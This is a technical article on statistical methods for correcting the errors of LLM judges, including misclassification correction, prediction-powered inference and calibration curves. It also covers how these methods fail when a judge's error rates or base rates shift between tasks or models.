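Dividing by $J$ magnifies sampling error. Suppose half of all answers are correct, people label 200 answers, and the example judge grades another 1,000. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for the average of the 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers is worth using only if its accuracy exceeds about 85%, even with unlimited answers for it to grade. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

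Other methods make better use of the labels if the labelled answers come from the same population as the new ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). The simplest version of PPI takes the share of new answers the judge marks correct and subtracts the judge's average overstatement on the labelled answers. A tuned version, PPI++, relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, and in the example it lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. The misclassification correction does worse because it uses the 200 labels only to measure the judge's mistakes, and not as direct evidence of the share of correct answers.

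That weakness is an advantage when the labels come from an older set with a different base rate. On old answers that are 50% correct, the example judge reports 60%, so simple PPI subtracts 10 points from whatever the judge reports later. On new answers that are 20% correct, the judge reports 42% and PPI gives 32%. The misclassification correction gives the correct 20% because it doesn't use the share of correct answers in the old set. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which the calibration answers were between 25% and 75% correct and the test answers were 50% correct. The misclassification correction was the only one of the five methods they compared that stayed unbiased.

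### When the judge's error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge passes the same fraction of correct answers, and the same fraction of incorrect ones, in both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers normally use the same judge and instructions for both. That is a good argument when the sets differ only in their proportions of correct and incorrect answers, such as when a developer has deliberately balanced the labelled set, but it is weak across tasks because some mistakes are much harder to notice than others. Suppose errors on the new task are subtle, so the judge still passes 90% of correct answers but passes 45% of incorrect ones instead of 30%. If 20% of answers are correct, the judge passes 54% of all answers, and the corrected estimate is 40%, twice the true share.

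Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, style or the type of prompt could change the error rates. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. This helps only with differences the developer thought to measure and has labels for.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates, even on identical questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges assess the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The judge Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's, and it passed more than 60% of each model's incorrect answers. Its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

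| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When two models share one set of error rates, $f$ cancels from the difference between their corrected scores, leaving the raw difference divided by $J$. Here that is −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. A shared correction can therefore enlarge the raw difference but can't reverse its sign, as long as $J$ is positive. If the judge favors the wrong model, the correction makes the error worse. Separate error rates avoid this in principle, but Gemma's $J$ is too close to zero for the result to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model,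 and it overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, $\Delta J$. An interval for $\Delta J$ that excludes zero is a warning against using the same correction for both models. An interval that includes zero gives little reassurance that sharing is safe, because changes in the two error rates can cancel out in $J$. For example, if a judge passes an extra 10% of one model's correct answers and an extra 10% of its incorrect ones, $J$ stays at 0.6 but the model's corrected score rises by 17 points.

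Fiedler's results on engineering questions include a case like this. Mistral Large passed 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's, a clear difference, yet the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction estimated it at 20.8. Developers should compare the two pass rates separately instead of relying on $\Delta J$.

Published corrections often assume, without testing it, that a judge's error rates carry over in this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's count of similar pairs of comments in scientific reviews. Its labelled set includes no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so it assumes that the error rates carry over to those pairs, which it calls "plausible but untested". In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting two experimental conditions separately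 reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, and the corrected interval includes zero. The paper notes that more calibration data would narrow that interval but would not establish that the judge makes the same errors on the calibration answers and the target answers.

Which answers people label also matters. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) measured agreement between a judge and human reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 cases selected because the judge had flagged them, and 0.42 on 200 random ones. The selection itself causes part of that gap, because a judge's verdicts hardly vary on answers it has already flagged. Companies often send only flagged answers to human reviewers. Those reviews are the wrong data for a correction because they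 leave out the bad answers the judge missed.

This kind of correction doesn't work for a judge that misses most problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for agents that carry out transactions caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of turns, the corrected defect rate is 50% if it never flags a good turn, but 33% if it wrongly flags 5% of good turns. In one batch, the paper's judge flagged nothing, so the corrected rate was at most zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

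Better judges reduce all of these errors. Among 30 combinations of judging method and model in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), those with higher balanced accuracy, $(1+J)/2$, estimated success rates more closely. For 24 agents, the most accurate judge's estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the human-judged rates. This supports using the judge to rank agents, but a judge that overstated every agent's success rate by 10 percentage points could have the same correlation.

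### Using the whole score

Landesberg and Narayan object to reducing a judge's output to pass or fail. Their method uses a small labelled sample to fit a curve from the judge's score to the average reference label, with the constraint that the curve never falls as the score increases. The estimated share is the average of the curve over all the new answers. They also recommend using answer length as an additional input, because judges often favor long answers regardless of quality.

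They compared the curve with the binary correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, where the judge's average $J$ was 0.41. With the same number of labels, the typical error was 0.4 points for the curve and 6.1 for the binary correction, and the curve's confidence intervals were about a ninth as wide. On code, $J$ was only 0.05, which makes the binary correction ill-conditioned. An error of one point in the reported share becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate.

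This is a strong argument for the curve when the labelled and new answers have the same base rate. When the base rates differ, the binary correction is more accurate, as Landesberg and Narayan found when they changed the mix of their calibration data. About 51% of the test labels were positive. The curve underestimated that share by 14 points when 30% of the calibration labels were positive, and overestimated it by 14 when 70% were. The binary correction stayed within a point of the truth on average. Without any shift, the typical error in this test was 0.9 points for the curve and 3.2 for the binary correction, so the curve's advantage was much smaller than in the main comparison.

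The curve fails because it records how often answers with a given score were correct in the old data, and that frequency depends on the old base rate. In the test above, about two thirds of the difference in base rates ended up in the estimate. The less information a judge's scores contain, the flatter the curve becomes and the closer the estimate stays to the old share. With a very weak judge, the binary correction gives estimates so unstable that a developer will notice, while the curve gives a steady figure that may be out of date.

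Landesberg and Narayan address this by testing whether 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new model differ, on average, from the curve's predictions. In their main benchmark, this check correctly flagged a model instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality the curve overstated by 31 points. It also found a bias of 6.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded its own code. But with 100 pass-or-fail labels, the standard error can be up to 5 points, so the check would often miss a bias of that size.

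### An audit across eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. They used eight tasks of 40 questions each, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and programming. A small language model answered the questions. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then gave a probability that the model's answer was correct. Twelve of the thirteen judges were open models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

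Each transfer moves one judge from an old task to a new one, and there are 56 transfers per judge. The eight primary judges account for 448 transfers, and five other judges account for 280. The primary judges also graded answers from a second small model, which added another 448 transfers and brought the total to 1,176.

For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from the old task and tested it on 24 answers from the new one. They kept the remaining 16 answers from the new task for methods that needed new data. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. A correction counts as harmful if it scores worse on the new task than the judge's raw probabilities.

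Temperature scaling can make the judge more or less confident but leaves a score of 50% unchanged. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can carry the old task's base rate into scores on the new task. The EM version starts from the Platt-scaled scores and adjusts them to a new base rate, which it estimates from the 16 new answers without using their labels.

| Correction | Change in Brier score, first answer model | Harmful (%) | Change in Brier score, second answer model | Harmful (%) |
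|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, old task | −0.147 | 13 | −0.143 | 8 |
| Platt, old task | −0.052 | 34 | −0.058 | 24 |
| Platt, old task, then EM | +0.023 | 49 | +0.043 | 59 |
| Temperature, seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17 | −0.152 | 9 |
| Temperature, 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9 | −0.155 | 5 |
| Platt, 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12 | −0.102 | 11 |

EM was the only method with a worse average score than the raw judge. With the first answer model, it worsened the score in 49% of transfers, but the 95% interval for its average effect runs from −0.050 to +0.088, so the average effect could be zero. EM started from Platt-scaled scores that were already 0.052 better than the raw ones, so the EM step itself made them 0.075 worse.

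The same EM algorithm helped when Afrin and Shihab created a true label shift by lowering the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points. Platt scaling alone scored 0.233, adding EM improved this to 0.214, and a correction using the known shares improved it to 0.173, so EM achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a change of task is not label shift, and they are surely right about a move from mathematics to summarization.

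But their experiment does not isolate that cause. The artificial test used 200 old answers and 2,000 new ones, while EM had only 16 new scores in the real transfers. The judges were also weak, with an average area under the curve of 0.61. A pass-or-fail judge with that area has a $J$ of 0.22, so a base rate estimated from 16 answers would have a standard error of nearly 60 percentage points. Noise alone could therefore have caused EM to do a lot of harm. An artificial label shift with 16 new answers would have distinguished the two explanations.

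With temperature scaling, the harm rate is 9% when the correction is fitted on 16 new labels and 13% when it is fitted on the old task, and the intervals overlap almost completely. With Platt scaling, the rates are 12% and 34%. Comparing the 9% with the 34% would mix the effect of new labels with the effect of changing methods. New labels therefore matter most for a correction that contains a constant, such as Platt scaling. In a fifth of the old-task Platt fits, the multiplier on the log-odds fell almost to zero, so the correction gave nearly every new answer the old task's base rate.

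The raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Temperature scaling with 16 new labels lowered the average to 0.243, barely better than 0.25. For these judges, most of the improvement came from removing unjustified confidence.

With better judges, the results look better for new labels and worse for old corrections. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters that Afrin and Shihab added later had a raw score of 0.299. Platt scaling from the old task made it worse by 0.018 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. The old correction made it worse by 0.052, and the new one improved it by the same amount and did no harm in any transfer. Claude is only one judge, but the pattern makes sense because a bad correction can do more damage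 when a judge's probabilities are already good.

Importance weighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, made no difference. The old and new questions were typically worded so differently that a classifier could separate them perfectly, which left no old examples that resembled the new task. In an artificial covariate shift where old and new examples overlapped, the same weighting improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

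Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts that a correction will fail. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.09 with the second answer model. The difference can mislead because a judge's probabilities can become wrong even when accuracy stays the same. For example, a judge might give half of all answers 25% and the other half 75%, and these probabilities might be right on the old task. On a new task, the answers it scores at 25% might be correct 75% of the time and the others 25% of the time. Half of the answers are correct on both tasks, so the base rate hasn't changed, but every probability is now wrong by 50 points.

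The transfers provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all reuse the same eight tasks and the primary results come from eight judges. With 24 test answers, a harmless correction can look harmful by chance. Both answer models had under 2 billion parameters, and stronger models make different and often subtler mistakes. Two tasks used word overlap with a reference as a rough measure of correctness. Every transfer also replaced one task entirely with another, while the mix of tasks a deployed assistant sees more often changes gradually, so the harm rates may overstate the harm from ordinary drift.

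### Why some labels are unavoidable

The poor results for EM raise the question of whether a better algorithm could calibrate a judge on a new task without labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that no algorithm can guarantee this without assumptions about how the labels relate to the answers and scores. Suppose that all new answers look the same to the algorithm and get the same score. In one possible world, 25% of them are correct, and in another, 75% are. The old labelled data are also the same in both worlds, so the algorithm has to output the same probability $q$ in each. Its errors are

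$$|q - 0.25| \quad\text{and}\quad |q - 0.75|$$

These two errors add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. The best choice, $q=0.5$, is wrong by 25 points in both worlds. If instead none of the answers are correct in one world and all of them are correct in the other, the same argument gives an error of at least 50 points in one of the worlds. More unlabelled answers don't help, because they are equally likely in both worlds.

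The theorem allows label-free methods to work, but only under an assumption, such as label shift or covariate shift, that rules out one of the worlds. If the assumption is false, the algorithm still returns a number, which may look reasonable.

A stable judge score is therefore weak evidence that a deployed model's quality is stable. Suppose the example judge keeps passing 60% of answers. If its error rates are unchanged, half of the answers are correct. But if a new style of answer makes it more lenient, so that it passes 95% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, only 22% are correct.

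A formal safety threshold has the same weakness. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers that a judge flags. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, a 5% limit on failures becomes a 14% limit on flagged answers, before any allowance for sampling error. If the judge flags only 60% of failures on a new task, and still flags 10% of good answers, the failure rate can reach 8% before the flagged share exceeds 14%.

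New labels from a random sample of deployment answers remove this ambiguity, provided the labelers apply the users' standards. The number needed depends on the purpose. In the audit, 16 labels were enough to reduce a judge's overconfidence. But an estimate of the share of acceptable answers based on 16 labels has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so a developer relying on it would usually miss a fall from 50% to 40%.
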